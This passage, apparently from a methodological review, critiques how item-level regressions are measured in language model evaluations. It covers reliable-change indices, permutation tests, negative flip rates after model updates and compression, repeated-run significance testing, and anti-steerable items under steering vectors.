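A high false-alarm rate in the middle of the scale does little harm if few items are there. Cacioli's results contain an inconsistency that has to be resolved before we can work out how many false alarms they could include. For the Llama pair, the percentages for the whole test amount to 426 changed items, 206 of them worse. The percentages for the 952 items left after the exclusions amount to 591 changed items, 270 of them worse, but this subset can't contain more changed items than the whole test.

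The standard error probably explains this. For Llama 3, an error of 0.058 and a reliability of 0.973 imply that the scores had an SD of 0.35. But 906 of the 2,000 items scored 0 and 524 scored 1, which makes the SD at least 0.41. The published error seems to combine the SD of the smaller set with the reliability of the whole test, the same mismatch that misclassified people in Evans's simulation. With the SDs of the whole test, the smallest reliable change is just over 0.2 instead of 0.167, so an item's score has to change by three answers in ten rather than two. The lower count, 426, fits that threshold. For Qwen, both calculations give 0.2, and its counts agree.

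Cacioli also reports reliability for a single run, 0.780 for Llama 3 and 0.958 for Qwen 3. By the split between data and prediction variance described earlier, the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the items is

Llama 3: (1 − 0.780) × 0.370 × 0.630 = 0.051

Qwen 3: (1 − 0.958) × 0.477 × 0.523 = 0.010

The chance that an unchanged item moves by at least two answers in ten never exceeds about 2.7 times its *p*(1 − *p*), and for three answers the factor is about 1.05. Unchanged items are equally noisy in both versions, so the less noisy version of each pair (Llama 3 and Qwen 3) limits how many false alarms to expect. Half of them will look like declines:

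| | Items counted as worse | False alarms to expect among them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, change of 0.2 or more | 270 | at most 140 |
| Llama, change of 0.3 or more | 206 | at most 55 |
| Qwen, change of 0.2 or more | 254 | at most 30 |

Cacioli's main finding therefore still holds despite the faulty error term. For Qwen, nearly nine in ten of the apparent declines are in items that really changed. These models gave the same verdict in all ten runs on most questions, so there was little noise. For Llama, false alarms could make up half of the count at the lower threshold. The table covers only items that hadn't changed at all, so the remaining declines still include some small ones that noise exaggerated.

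### A permutation test that only tests direction

Cacioli checked the counts against 1,000 random permutations of the version labels. For Qwen, 95% of the permutations gave 299 or fewer declines. The actual count was 254, and Cacioli concluded that label shuffling could produce that many. This seems to contradict the estimate above, in which noise explains at most 30 of the declines.

The two are consistent, given how the permutations seem to have been done. Cacioli calls them "block-level", and the numbers match a procedure that keeps each item's ten runs together and swaps the whole block between versions. Like shuffling one run per version, this procedure can't change the total number of changed items. Qwen has 560 in every permutation, and only the split between gains and losses varies, as it would in 560 coin tosses. The 95th percentile for the number of heads in 560 tosses is about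 299, which is the figure Cacioli reports. For 426 tosses it is about 230, and Cacioli reports 229 for Llama.

So the test can show only whether gains and losses are about equally common, not whether the items changed. Qwen's 306 gains are slightly more than chance would produce if gains and losses were equally likely, which is consistent with the rise in the average. The 254 losses could not have been significant on this test because they are fewer than half of the changes.

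For Llama, Cacioli reports that both gains (321) and losses (270) exceeded the threshold of 229. But the threshold came from a count of 426 changed items, and the gains and losses from a count of 591. Gains and losses from the same count can't both exceed a threshold that is more than half of their total. In the count of 426, there are 220 gains and 206 losses, and neither exceeds 229.

To test whether items changed, the evaluator has to shuffle individual runs, as Xu and Wu do, not blocks. Suppose an item passes 7 of 10 runs on the old version and 4 of 10 on the new one. If those 20 results are split at random into two groups of ten, the groups differ by three or more passes 37% of the time, so the decline is weak evidence that the item changed.

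### An error for each item

The simplest repair is to calculate the error separately for each item. With *n* runs per version and a pass rate of *m* over both versions together, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × *m*(1 − *m*)/*n*)

For the item that went from 7 to 4, *m* is 0.55 and the standard error is 0.222. The index is −0.3/0.222 = −1.35, so the item hasn't reliably changed. With the shared error for Llama, the index would have been −3.5.

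Combining both versions in *m* can keep the index from counting as reliable a difference that could easily be chance. Suppose an item goes from 10 passes in 10 runs to 7. If the evaluator estimates the error from the two pass rates separately, the old version appears to have no noise because it never failed, and the index is −2.07, which counts as reliable. But randomly dealing the 17 passes and 3 failures between the versions produces a gap that large 21% of the time. With the combined rate, the index is −1.88, just short of the threshold. An exact test avoids the approximation by counting every possible way of dealing the results.

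With item-specific errors, the false-alarm rate drops from 50% to 4% for an item at 0.5, and from 24% to 1% for an item at 0.1, but ten runs now detect very little. For the item whose pass probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the detection rate is 80% with the shared error and its threshold of 0.2, and 29% with the item-specific error. Getting back to 80% takes about 32 runs per version, and more if the evaluator also corrects for testing hundreds of items at once.

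Cacioli recommends running each item at least three times instead of once, which still takes little compute, because three runs already give a reliability of 0.90. The reliability is that high because the items differ so much in difficulty, so it shows that three runs can separate easy items from hard ones. Three runs are still too few to show that an individual item changed. Even if an item goes from three passes to three failures, randomly splitting the six results between the two conditions would produce a gap that large, in either direction, one time in ten.

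Another way to give each item its own error is to describe its pass probability by a range of plausible values. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) does this with a separate beta distribution for each prompt, a curve between 0 and 1 that narrows as runs accumulate. An item that passes ten out of ten no longer has an error of zero, because the curve still allows a pass probability of 0.9. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends reporting an interval of plausible values for each result and declaring a difference only if two intervals don't overlap. This rule would be very strict for single items, because two 95% intervals of equal width separate only when the difference reaches 2.8 times its standard error. Noise produces a difference that large about 0.6% of the time instead of 5%, so the rule would miss even more real declines.

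### Borrowing information from other items

A hierarchical model estimates each item's pass probability by combining its ten runs, which provide little information on their own, with the results from all 2,000 items, which provide much more about what items on this test are usually like. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which proposes rules for ending an evaluation early, describes the two extremes that such a model avoids: treating all items as if they had the same pass probability, and treating them as unrelated, which ignores that they test the same model on similar problems.

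A common version, the beta-binomial model, assumes that the pass probabilities of all items follow one beta curve and that each run of an item passes or fails independently with that item's probability. Fitting the curve takes only two numbers. For Llama 3, the average of 0.370 and the single-run reliability of 0.780 give a U-shaped curve, which predicts that about 970 of the 2,000 items will fail all ten runs and about 470 will pass all ten. The actual numbers were 906 and 524, a decent fit for such a simple model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that a beta-binomial model fitted results on GAIA, a test of AI agents, better than a plain binomial one.

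Even with a good model of one version, the evaluator can't estimate change without an assumption about how an item's two pass probabilities are related. With ten runs per version, the choice of assumption can change the conclusion. Suppose an item goes from 10 passes to 8. If all pass probabilities are equally plausible and the two versions are independent, there is an 89% chance that the item got worse. If instead 80% of items don't change at all and only the other 20% behave as just described, the chance is 14%. A hierarchical model can estimate the share of unchanged items from the whole test, but the evaluator still has to choose the form of the model, and should try more than one if publishing such probabilities.

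Chalmers and Campbell tested a similar idea in simulations of patients. They moved each patient's estimated score towards the group average, using one average before treatment and another after it. This detected real change more often, in some cases by more than ten percentage points, without raising more false alarms. As with the Hageman-Arrindell method, however, an average improvement can hide the decline of a patient who got worse. Chalmers and Campbell suggest also calculating the estimate without the group's information for anyone who seems to differ from the group. When a model update raises the average, the items that got worse are the ones that differ, so an evaluator should always calculate both estimates.

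### Counting declines without naming the items

An evaluator who only wants to know how many items got worse has a much easier problem than one who needs to know which ones. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) gives the example of a million people and a record of who had the flu in each of five years. Five years are far too few to estimate one person's risk, but the million records together are enough to estimate quite accurately how risk is distributed among them. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) traces the idea to work on psychological tests that Frederic Lord published in the 1960s.

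*Optimal Estimation of Change in a Population of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and Kakade, 2019) extends the method to measurements taken before and after an event. With ten runs of each version, an item can have 0 to 10 passes before and 0 to 10 after, so it falls into one of 121 cells. The method searches for the mix of before-and-after pass probabilities that makes the observed cell counts most likely. From that mix, the evaluator can calculate the share of items whose pass probability fell by more than any given amount, such as 0.1. McAleavey's calculation for young patients had the same aim but had to assume a normal curve. This method uses the known binomial formula for the noise and allows the changes to have any distribution.

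Using the observed pass rates directly is much less efficient. The error is then inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so quadrupling the runs only halves it. With few runs and very many items, the error of the method by Vinayak and colleagues is inversely proportional to the number of runs itself, so quadrupling the runs cuts it to a quarter. They prove that no method can improve on this rate. When each item has only a few runs, two sets of items with different amounts of change can produce exactly the same pattern of results, and no analysis can then distinguish them. Their simulations used a million items, and a test with 2,000 will give less precise estimates.

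One summary needs no search at all. For each item, take the squared difference between the two observed pass rates and subtract the noise:

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)]/(*n* − 1)

Here *p* and *q* are the observed pass rates before and after. For the item that went from 7 to 4, the estimate is 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04. The estimate for a single item is meaningless on its own and can be negative, but the average over all items is an unbiased estimate of the mean squared change in pass probability. Yorke estimates the same quantity from single answers by subtracting rerun rates.

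Cacioli doesn't report the squared differences, but the published averages set a lower limit on their mean. Llama's 952 remaining items moved by 0.31 on average, so the mean squared difference over all 2,000 items was at least 0.31² × 952/2,000 = 0.046. Noise accounts for 0.011 of that, so at least three quarters of the mean squared change was real. The same calculation gives 97% for Qwen. This is better evidence that the items changed than the index or the permutation test provides, and it doesn't depend on a threshold, but it doesn't distinguish gains from losses. The evaluator needs the full distribution, or enough runs to judge the items one by one, to do that.

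### What carries over from the clinic

The basic rule of the clinical method is to compare a difference with the measurement error before calling it a change. This rule applies to language models as it stands, and so does the practice of counting improvement and deterioration separately. The reliability coefficient isn't needed, because an evaluator with repeated runs can measure the error on each item directly. Cacioli correctly presents the index as a simple approximation and beta-binomial and hierarchical models as the better option.

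The category of "no reliable change" needs more care with models than with patients. With ten runs and item-specific errors, the item that falls from 0.9 to 0.6 ends up in this category about 70% of the time, alongside items that are stable. Xu and Wu therefore divide the category in two. An item is "practically equivalent" if its confidence interval rules out a change of 0.2 or more in either direction, and "inconclusive" if it doesn't.

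Items at the ceiling look the most stable, and they may make up most of a safety test. Suppose a model always refuses a dangerous request, and after an update it complies one time in ten. If the updated model is run ten times, it has a 35% chance of refusing every time. The index would then show no change, and Cacioli's exclusion rule would remove the item from the analysis.

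## How many items get worse when a model is updated or compressed?

Researchers were counting lost items in image recognition before they did so in language models. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, describe a photo app whose new version makes mistakes on old photos that the previous version had handled correctly. Even if the total number of mistakes has fallen, the user sees a step backward. They measure this with the negative flip rate:

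negative flip rate = (items the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all items)

In the four-cell table at the start, this is *b*/*N*, which can't exceed the new model's error rate.

This cap makes it hard to compare easy tests with difficult ones, so researchers have also divided the flips by other totals. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) divides by the number of errors the new model makes and calls the result the negative flip impact. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of items the old model got right, but keeps the name "negative flip rate". Yan and colleagues add a relative rate, which divides the flips by the number expected if the two models made their errors independently.

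The choice matters less for ranking updates than for how alarming they sound. Here are all four measures for two of Yan and colleagues' comparisons, which start from the same small image network:

| | Same network, trained again | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, old and new | 30.2% and 30.3% | 30.2% and 25.9% |
| Negative flips, share of all images | 6.4% | 4.9% |
| Share of the new model's errors | 21% | 19% |
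| Share of the old model's correct answers | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Share of the flips expected from independent errors | 30% | 27% |

The left column is a control for chance in training. Training the old design again lost more images than upgrading to the larger network, which lost 4.9%, so that figure is not evidence that the larger network caused the losses.

The negative flip impact removes the cap, but it doesn't measure how many items got worse on a safety test if the old model passed every item. Every error by the new model is then a negative flip, so the impact is 100% whether the new model fails one item or a hundred.

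### From classifiers to language models

In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) applied the measure to language tasks. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and then replaced it with a larger version. Accuracy rose by 0.35 points, and the negative flip rate was 2.82%, about eight times the gain, mainly because the gain was so small. Even fine-tuning the original model again with a different random seed gave a negative flip rate of 2.32%.

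Cai and colleagues studied systems that turn a spoken request into a command for a virtual assistant. Moving to a larger model raised the share of requests parsed perfectly by 1.3 percentage points. A quarter of the larger model's errors were on requests that the smaller one had parsed correctly.

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, applied the measure to larger language models. They fine-tuned Llama 1 and Llama 2 (7 billion parameters each) in the same way for HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text. Accuracy was almost the same, at 72.74% for Llama 1 and 72.91% for Llama 2, but 10.27% of the items went from right to wrong. These figures imply that 10.44% went from wrong to right. Losses were much rarer when the new model was clearly better. Phi 2 scored eight points higher than Phi 1.5, and only 3.1% of the items went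 from right to wrong.

Their highest figure, "more than 60%", comes from a summarization task and uses a different criterion, counting any fall in a word-overlap score as a negative flip. From Llama 1 to Llama 2, 49% of the summaries got worse by this measure, while the average score rose slightly. If every score shifted a little at random, about half would fall, so 49% is close to what harmless rewording would produce.

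Echterhoff and colleagues also trained an add-on that steers the new model back towards the old model's answers where the new one goes wrong. On HellaSwag, it cut the negative flip rate by 40%, from 10.27% to 6.10%. Accuracy also rose, to 79.5%, and a model that makes fewer errors tends to have fewer negative flips. The share of errors that were negative flips fell by only about a fifth, from 38% to 30%, so roughly half of the 40% reduction came from the model making fewer errors overall.

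### Compression, which is supposed to change nothing

Compression is meant to make a model cheaper to run without changing its answers, so a large gross change is harder to excuse than it would be after a model update, which is meant to change them. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted flips, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, for several ways of compressing a model. Storing the weights of Yi-6B in 8 bits changed its accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 0.00 points, but 3.62% of its answers flipped. The clearest case is Cohere's Command R+ on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. At 8 bits its score stayed at 69.5%, but it failed 82 problems it had previously solved and solved 82 it had previously failed.

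Random damage to a model can repair as many answers as it breaks, even though a right answer to a four-option question can go wrong in three ways and a wrong one can be corrected in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain this balance by the margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. For Llama 2 70B, the margin averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so wrong answers were easier to change.

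Their figures for that model at 4 bits show how the gains and losses nearly cancel. The model originally answered 63% of the questions correctly. Compression changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones, which amount to 3.2% and 4.9% of all questions. Half of the changed wrong answers became right, well above the third expected from blind guessing. The model therefore gained 2.4% of all questions and lost 3.2%, so its average score fell by only 0.8 points. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) builds on the same idea, that the number of decisions that change depends on how many had a margin close to zero.

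Dutta and colleagues give some evidence that these flips matter to users, but it is weaker than it looks. They had GPT-4 grade longer answers to 80 two-part questions, and the score of Llama 2 70B fell from 7.4 to about 7.0 out of 10 under most of the compression methods. But some compressed versions of the 13-billion-parameter model scored about 0.3 points higher than the original, which they attribute to noise in the grading. A fall of 0.4 is not much larger, and since every compressed version was compared with the same score for the original, all the falls could come from that one score being too high by chance. They also did not measure how many answers change when the original model is rerun. In the restart tests described earlier, the noise from rerunning came close to the effect of the mildest 8-bit compression, though the effect of 4-bit compression was clearly larger.

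Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, shows that the pattern is general. Singh used public records of individual answers to make 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The median gross change was 12.0% of items, while the median net change was 2.2 points. The two models had equal scores in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different items right. The median gross change was lower for newer compression methods (4.8%) than for older ones (13.7%).

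In both groups the gross change was about five times the net change, but this ratio depends partly on the number of questions in the test. If 12% of the answers on a 150-question test flip at random, chance alone typically moves the score by about 2 points. With 15,000 questions, the same flip rate would typically move the score by 0.2 points, and the ratio of gross to net change would be ten times as large. Many of Singh's tests are small, so much of the net change may be due to chance.

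Most of this work measures correct answers rather than aligned behaviour. An exception is *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026), which uses 12,148 questions about people where the text doesn't contain enough information to answer. The right response is "unknown", and a common wrong one is a stereotype. Rath and Maliakkal ran three models five times on each question and selected the questions on which the uncompressed model never chose the stereotype. These are the shares on which the compressed model chose it at least once:

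| | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

Items selected for a perfect record can look worse on the next test by chance alone, an effect called regression to the mean. A model that picks the stereotype 5% of the time has a 77% chance of avoiding it in five runs, and then a 23% chance of picking it at least once in the next five. The uncompressed models were not rerun to measure this effect. The 8-bit column is a rough substitute because it includes both this noise and any real effect of mild compression. It stays below 1%, though that may be slightly too low because every version used the same five random seeds. Most of the damage at 3 bits is therefore probably real.

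The selection also leaves out improvements. 3-bit compression reduced the rate of stereotyped answers from 96% to 71% on questions where the uncompressed models had almost always chosen the stereotype. Overall, the rate still rose from 17.5% to 24.2%.

Rath and Maliakkal argue that standard quality checks would miss the damage at 4 bits. They say that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by less than 3% in all three models, but their table shows rises of 4.0%, 2.8% and 10.5%. Their argument does hold for Mistral, which had the most new stereotypes and the smallest rise in perplexity. These checks may also miss lost refusals. *Exact on Paper* (2026) cites evidence that compressing a model's working memory of the conversation can remove refusals while barely changing perplexity.

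### Fifty runs per item

Apart from Rath and Maliakkal's, the counts so far come from one answer per item and version, so they mix real losses with noise. Xu and Wu separated the two in commercial models. They first tried 11 candidate tests on a small scale to find ones on which an update could make a visible difference. In each of three categories, they chose the test with the largest share of items whose outcome was uncertain for at least one model, and required that share to be at least 35%. They selected 500 questions from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), 100 from the hard part of Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and all 300 prompts of IFBench (instruction following). They ran each item 50 times on each of three models, which produced 135,000 answers.

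Each item then goes through a test with three conditions. Suppose GPT-5.4 passes an IFBench prompt in 25 of 50 runs and GPT-5.5 passes it in 12 of 50.

1. **Fisher's exact test.** There are 37 passes among the 100 runs. If chance alone had dealt them to the two versions, a gap at least this large would appear 1.2% of the time. This figure is the p-value.
2. **False-discovery control.** A cut-off of 5% would flag up to 15 of 300 prompts even if nothing had changed. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most 5% × *k*/300. It accepts those *k* prompts, of which on average no more than 5% should be false alarms. Here *k* was 65, which makes the cut-off 1.08%, so the example prompt just misses it. With 11 passes instead of 12, its p-value would be 0.6% and it would count.
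3. **A minimum shift.** The pass rate must also change by at least 0.2. This removed only six of the 65 prompts.

In the middle of the scale, the second condition is stricter than the third, the minimum shift. A prompt that starts at 25 passes must lose 14 of them, a drop of 0.28, before it counts as worse. The minimum shift matters near the ends. A prompt that falls from 50 passes to 41 easily meets the first two conditions, but its drop of 0.18 is too small to meet the third.

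Xu and Wu sort the remaining items into the two classes described earlier, "practically equivalent" and "inconclusive", using a 95% confidence interval. The full results, in percent of items except for the change in the average, are:

| Upgrade | Test | Average (points) | Better | Worse | Equivalent | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2 | 5.0 | 77.0 | 9.8 |
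| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0 | 6.0 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 55.7 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 80.4 | 7.6 |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 57.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8 | 4.8 | 76.8 | 7.6 |
| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 15.0 |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7 | 13.3 | 54.3 | 21.7 |

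In every row where the average rose, 4.4% to 8.3% of the items got reliably worse, and in every row where it fell, 6.7% to 10.7% got reliably better. The abstract's gains of "up to 7.3" points and losses of "up to 8.3%" come from different tests. The 7.3-point gain in mathematics came with a loss of six problems out of 100 (6%). With so few problems, the rate for similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12%.

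The direct upgrade from GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol combines the other two upgrades, so it isn't a third independent result, but it does show that some changes reverse. In mathematics, 23% of the problems changed reliably in the first step and 24% in the second, but only 15% differed between the first model and the last. A developer who skips the middle version would never see some of these losses.

As a check, Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels within each item and repeated the classification 1,000 times. In at least 95% of these shuffles, no item counted as changed. They conclude that every reliable change lies above the noise. This is too strong, because when nothing has changed, false-discovery control flags any items in at most about 5% of cases, so the shuffles were almost certain to give this result. When many items really have changed, the cut-off loosens, and up to 5% of the flagged items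 can be false alarms. Across the nine rows that would be about 23 of 457, too few to overturn the finding.

The order of the runs is a more practical weakness. Xu and Wu ran each model in a single period, finishing one before starting the next, over two weeks in July and August 2026. If the service behaved differently in the second week, the difference would look like an effect of the update. The choice of tests also favoured items with uncertain outcomes, so the shares shouldn't be read as rates for ordinary use. On MMLU-Pro, only 2 of the 30 items tried had an uncertain outcome.

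### When the scoring rule decides

On IFBench, as mentioned earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol does worse than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring but about the same under loose scoring, which ignores surface format. The choice of rule also changes the verdict on the direct upgrade from GPT-5.4:

| Upgrade | Strict scoring | Loose scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | +1.9 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | −3.9 | −0.04 |
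| GPT-5.4 → 5.6 Sol | −2.0 | +0.7 |

The raw counts explain the middle row. Out of 15,000 answers, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 585 fewer correct answers than GPT-5.5. It gave 581 more that failed only on format and just six more that were wrong under both rules.

Some prompts may have got worse even though the average under loose scoring didn't change. Xu and Wu report that 13.3% of prompts declined in this upgrade under the strict rule, but they don't report the same count under the loose one. It could be close to zero, or it could include many real losses offset by an equal number of gains. They have published all the answers, so anyone can rescore them.

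When the grader is itself a language model, updating it can also change the grades. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of several models judge how relevant texts were to search queries, then compared their grades with those of human assessors. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini lowered exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6% with one set of instructions but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with another. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the humans more often than version 3.1, but got 5.7% of the cases wrong where the older version had been right.

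To check for noise, Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash version three times and found that the average agreement varied by less than 0.1 points. This supports their comparison of averages but not their count of lost judgements, because many individual grades can flip while the average stays the same. For safety tests graded by a model, the evaluator should store the old model's answers and have the new grader rescore them, so that the same grader scores both sets of answers.

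### How many losses does the test miss?

Even 50 runs per item can overlook a large decline. For an item whose pass probability falls from *p* to *q*, the number of runs per version needed to detect the fall 80% of the time, at a cut-off of 5%, is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

Here 0.84 is the extra distance needed to clear the usual threshold of 1.96 four times out of five. For a fall from 0.5 to 0.3,

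*n* = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.04 ≈ 90

Fisher's test is slightly stricter than this approximation and needs about 103 runs. With 50 runs, it would detect the fall only about 45% of the time, or about 20% once the cut-off is tightened to allow for hundreds of items. At that tighter cut-off, it should still catch a larger drop, from 0.9 to 0.6, about three quarters of the time.

The minimum shift limits how much more runs would help. If the true drop is exactly 0.2, the observed drop will be below 0.2 about half the time, however many runs there are. An evaluator who wants to catch most declines of 0.2 needs to lower the minimum, to 0.1 for example, and run each item more often.

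Xu and Wu's shares therefore probably understate how many items truly got worse by 0.2 or more. Some items are wrongly counted, because a true drop of 0.15 can show up as an observed drop of 0.25. Adding the "inconclusive" column gives a rough upper limit. On IFBench, 8.3% of the prompts got reliably worse from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and 24.7% were inconclusive, so at most about a third declined by 0.2 or more. The true share is likely to be much closer to 8% than to 33%, because the inconclusive prompts also include gains and smaller changes.

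A threshold of 0.2 works poorly for rare, serious failures. If a model refuses a harmful request in all 50 runs and its successor complies in three of 50, the item still counts as "practically equivalent".

Xu and Wu would have needed 243,000 answers instead of 135,000 to give every item 90 runs. Fewer answers would be needed if researchers could predict which items an update is likely to harm and give only those the extra runs. Sheng and Lu looked for predictors of harm in updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The new model's confidence in its answer was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, adding a measure of how differently the two versions rated the same answer helped more often. No predictor worked best for every update. The evidence on code is limited because one of the two coding tests had only 10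 to 17 negative flips per update, and all the flips come from single runs.

Without a dependable predictor, an evaluator can still run every item ten times on each version, then run the items that seem to have declined another hundred times. The evaluator should use only the second set of runs to estimate the size of the loss, to avoid regression to the mean.

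## Which alignment interventions make some items worse, and how many?

Developers update a model for many reasons at once, but they apply a steering vector to change a single behaviour, so its losses should be easier to trace. The usual recipe, Contrastive Activation Addition, starts from questions with two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. For honesty, the question might be whether the sky is often blue, with "Yes" as the intended answer. The researcher gives the model every question twice, once with each answer filled in, and records the activations at the answer in one of the middle layers. The steering vector is the average difference:

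steering vector = average of (activations with intended answer − activations with opposite answer)

When the model later works on a new question, the researcher adds the vector to the activations in the same layer, multiplied by a strength λ:

steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The vector includes anything the intended answers share and the opposite answers lack, even if it is unrelated to honesty.

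Researchers score an item by its logit difference, which is the logit of the intended answer minus the logit of the opposite one. Logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities. If steering raises the difference, the intended answer becomes more likely relative to the opposite one.

### Steering that backfires

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how steering affected individual items as well as the average. They made steering vectors for 40 datasets, most of them about a model's personality or its attitude to risky behaviour, and applied them to Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen 1.5 (14 billion). In every dataset, steering moved the model away from the intended answer on some items, which they call anti-steerable items. In several datasets, almost half the items were anti-steerable.

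The effects formed one cluster around a clearly positive value where steering worked well, but often formed two where it worked badly, sometimes with one below zero. An average close to zero can then mean that the vector strongly affects nearly every item, but in opposite directions, much as Bergin found for psychotherapy patients.

Part of the explanation is the letters "(A)" and "(B)" that label each question's two answers. Tan and colleagues had randomly assigned the intended answer to one letter or the other, so the letters should have cancelled out of the vector. But steering still worked better when the intended answer was B on a dataset about accepting neutral changes to one's goals, and when it was A on a dataset about a model's self-awareness. The letters, or the words "Yes" and "No", explained much of the variation between items in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained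 in others.

An item may therefore have got worse in these tests because the vector pushed the model towards the wrong letter, which has little bearing on how the model would behave in a conversation. An evaluator can check this by swapping the letters and steering again. If the item then improves, the vector was probably acting on the letter.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* repeated the count on 36 of these datasets, using only Llama 2 and seven types of training prompt, some of which added instructions or worked examples. All seven types raised the logit difference on average, and none was clearly best. The share of samples that moved the wrong way ranged from 29% to 43% across prompt types, as mentioned at the start, and from 3% to 50% across datasets. On the six datasets that were hardest to steer, about half the samples got worse, and with some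 prompt types the average did too.

The two studies count slightly different things. The 2025 study compares the steered model with the unsteered one, usually at λ = 1. Tan and colleagues measure the logit difference at seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5, where negative values steer away from the behaviour, and fit a straight line. They call an item anti-steerable if the line slopes downwards. Suppose an item's logit difference rises from 0 to 1, 2 and 3 as λ goes from −1.5 to 0, then falls to 2.8, 2.6 and 2.4 as λ goes to 1.5. The line slopes upwards, at 0.8 per unit of λ, because steering away from the behaviour has such a strong effect, but steering towards the behaviour still makes this item worse. The slope reasonably summarises how much control a vector gives, but a developer who plans to steer in only one direction needs the comparison with the unsteered model.

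### How bad is an anti-steerable item?

Both counts depend only on the sign of a change, so they treat a tiny shift and a reversal alike. If the model has to choose between two answers, a logit difference of *m* gives the intended one a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^(−*m*)):

| Logit difference | Chance of the intended answer | Anti-steerable? | Does the likelier answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 → 2.9 | 95.3% → 94.8% | Yes | No |
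| 0.5 → −0.5 | 62% → 38% | Yes | Yes |
| −2.0 → −0.2 | 12% → 45% | No | No |

Steering counts as a failure on the first item and a success on the third, yet the steered model is still far more likely to give the intended answer on the first than on the third. The published shares don't show how many anti-steerable items resemble the first item and how many resemble the second.

Rerunning the unsteered model should change almost nothing, because the model calculates its logits rather than sampling them. The choice of training examples also matters little if there are enough of them. The 2025 study found that vectors made from different sets of 200 to 500 examples point in almost the same direction, although vectors made from 5 to 30 examples vary widely. But a random vector should also move about half the items the wrong way, so the 50% on the worst datasets is no better than random steering.

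A share of this kind is also less informative about individual items than it seems. If the shifts are normally distributed, the share below zero depends only on the mean shift divided by the standard deviation (SD). A share of 43% corresponds to a mean of 0.18 SDs, 29% to 0.55 SDs and 3% to 1.88 SDs. "A third of the items got worse" then just means that the mean shift is less than half the SD. The share adds information when the distribution is not normal, as with the two clusters that Tan and colleagues found.

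### Can anyone predict where steering will fail?

The 2025 study found two warning signs in the training data. Each training question yields its own difference between the two sets of activations. Cosine similarity measures how far two such lists of numbers point in the same direction, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for directions at right angles. When the differences from individual questions agreed closely, steering had a larger average effect and fewer anti-steerable samples. The other sign is how well the vector separates the two kinds of answer. The researcher measures how far each answer's activations lie along the vector and calculates

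*d*′ = distance between the two means / √(average of the two variances)

A larger *d*′ means less overlap, and again more reliable steering. Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, argues that both signs have the same cause. Steering adds the same vector every time, which can't work well if the model doesn't represent the behaviour along a single direction.

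A developer can calculate both measures before steering anything, but they predict which behaviours will be hard to steer, not which items will get worse. The choice of training prompt might well affect which items get worse. Vectors made from the same questions with different prompt types performed about equally well on average, but some pairs were almost at right angles (cosine similarity as low as 0.07), so they could easily harm different items.

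A vector can also separate texts with a trait from texts without it very well, yet suppress the trait when added. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such vectors in some attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. These vectors reverse the average effect, which is a different problem from a minority of anti-steerable items. This matters for Inference-Time Intervention, a popular method that selects the heads that detect a trait best and steers all of them at once. Steering some of those heads may counteract the effect of steering the others.
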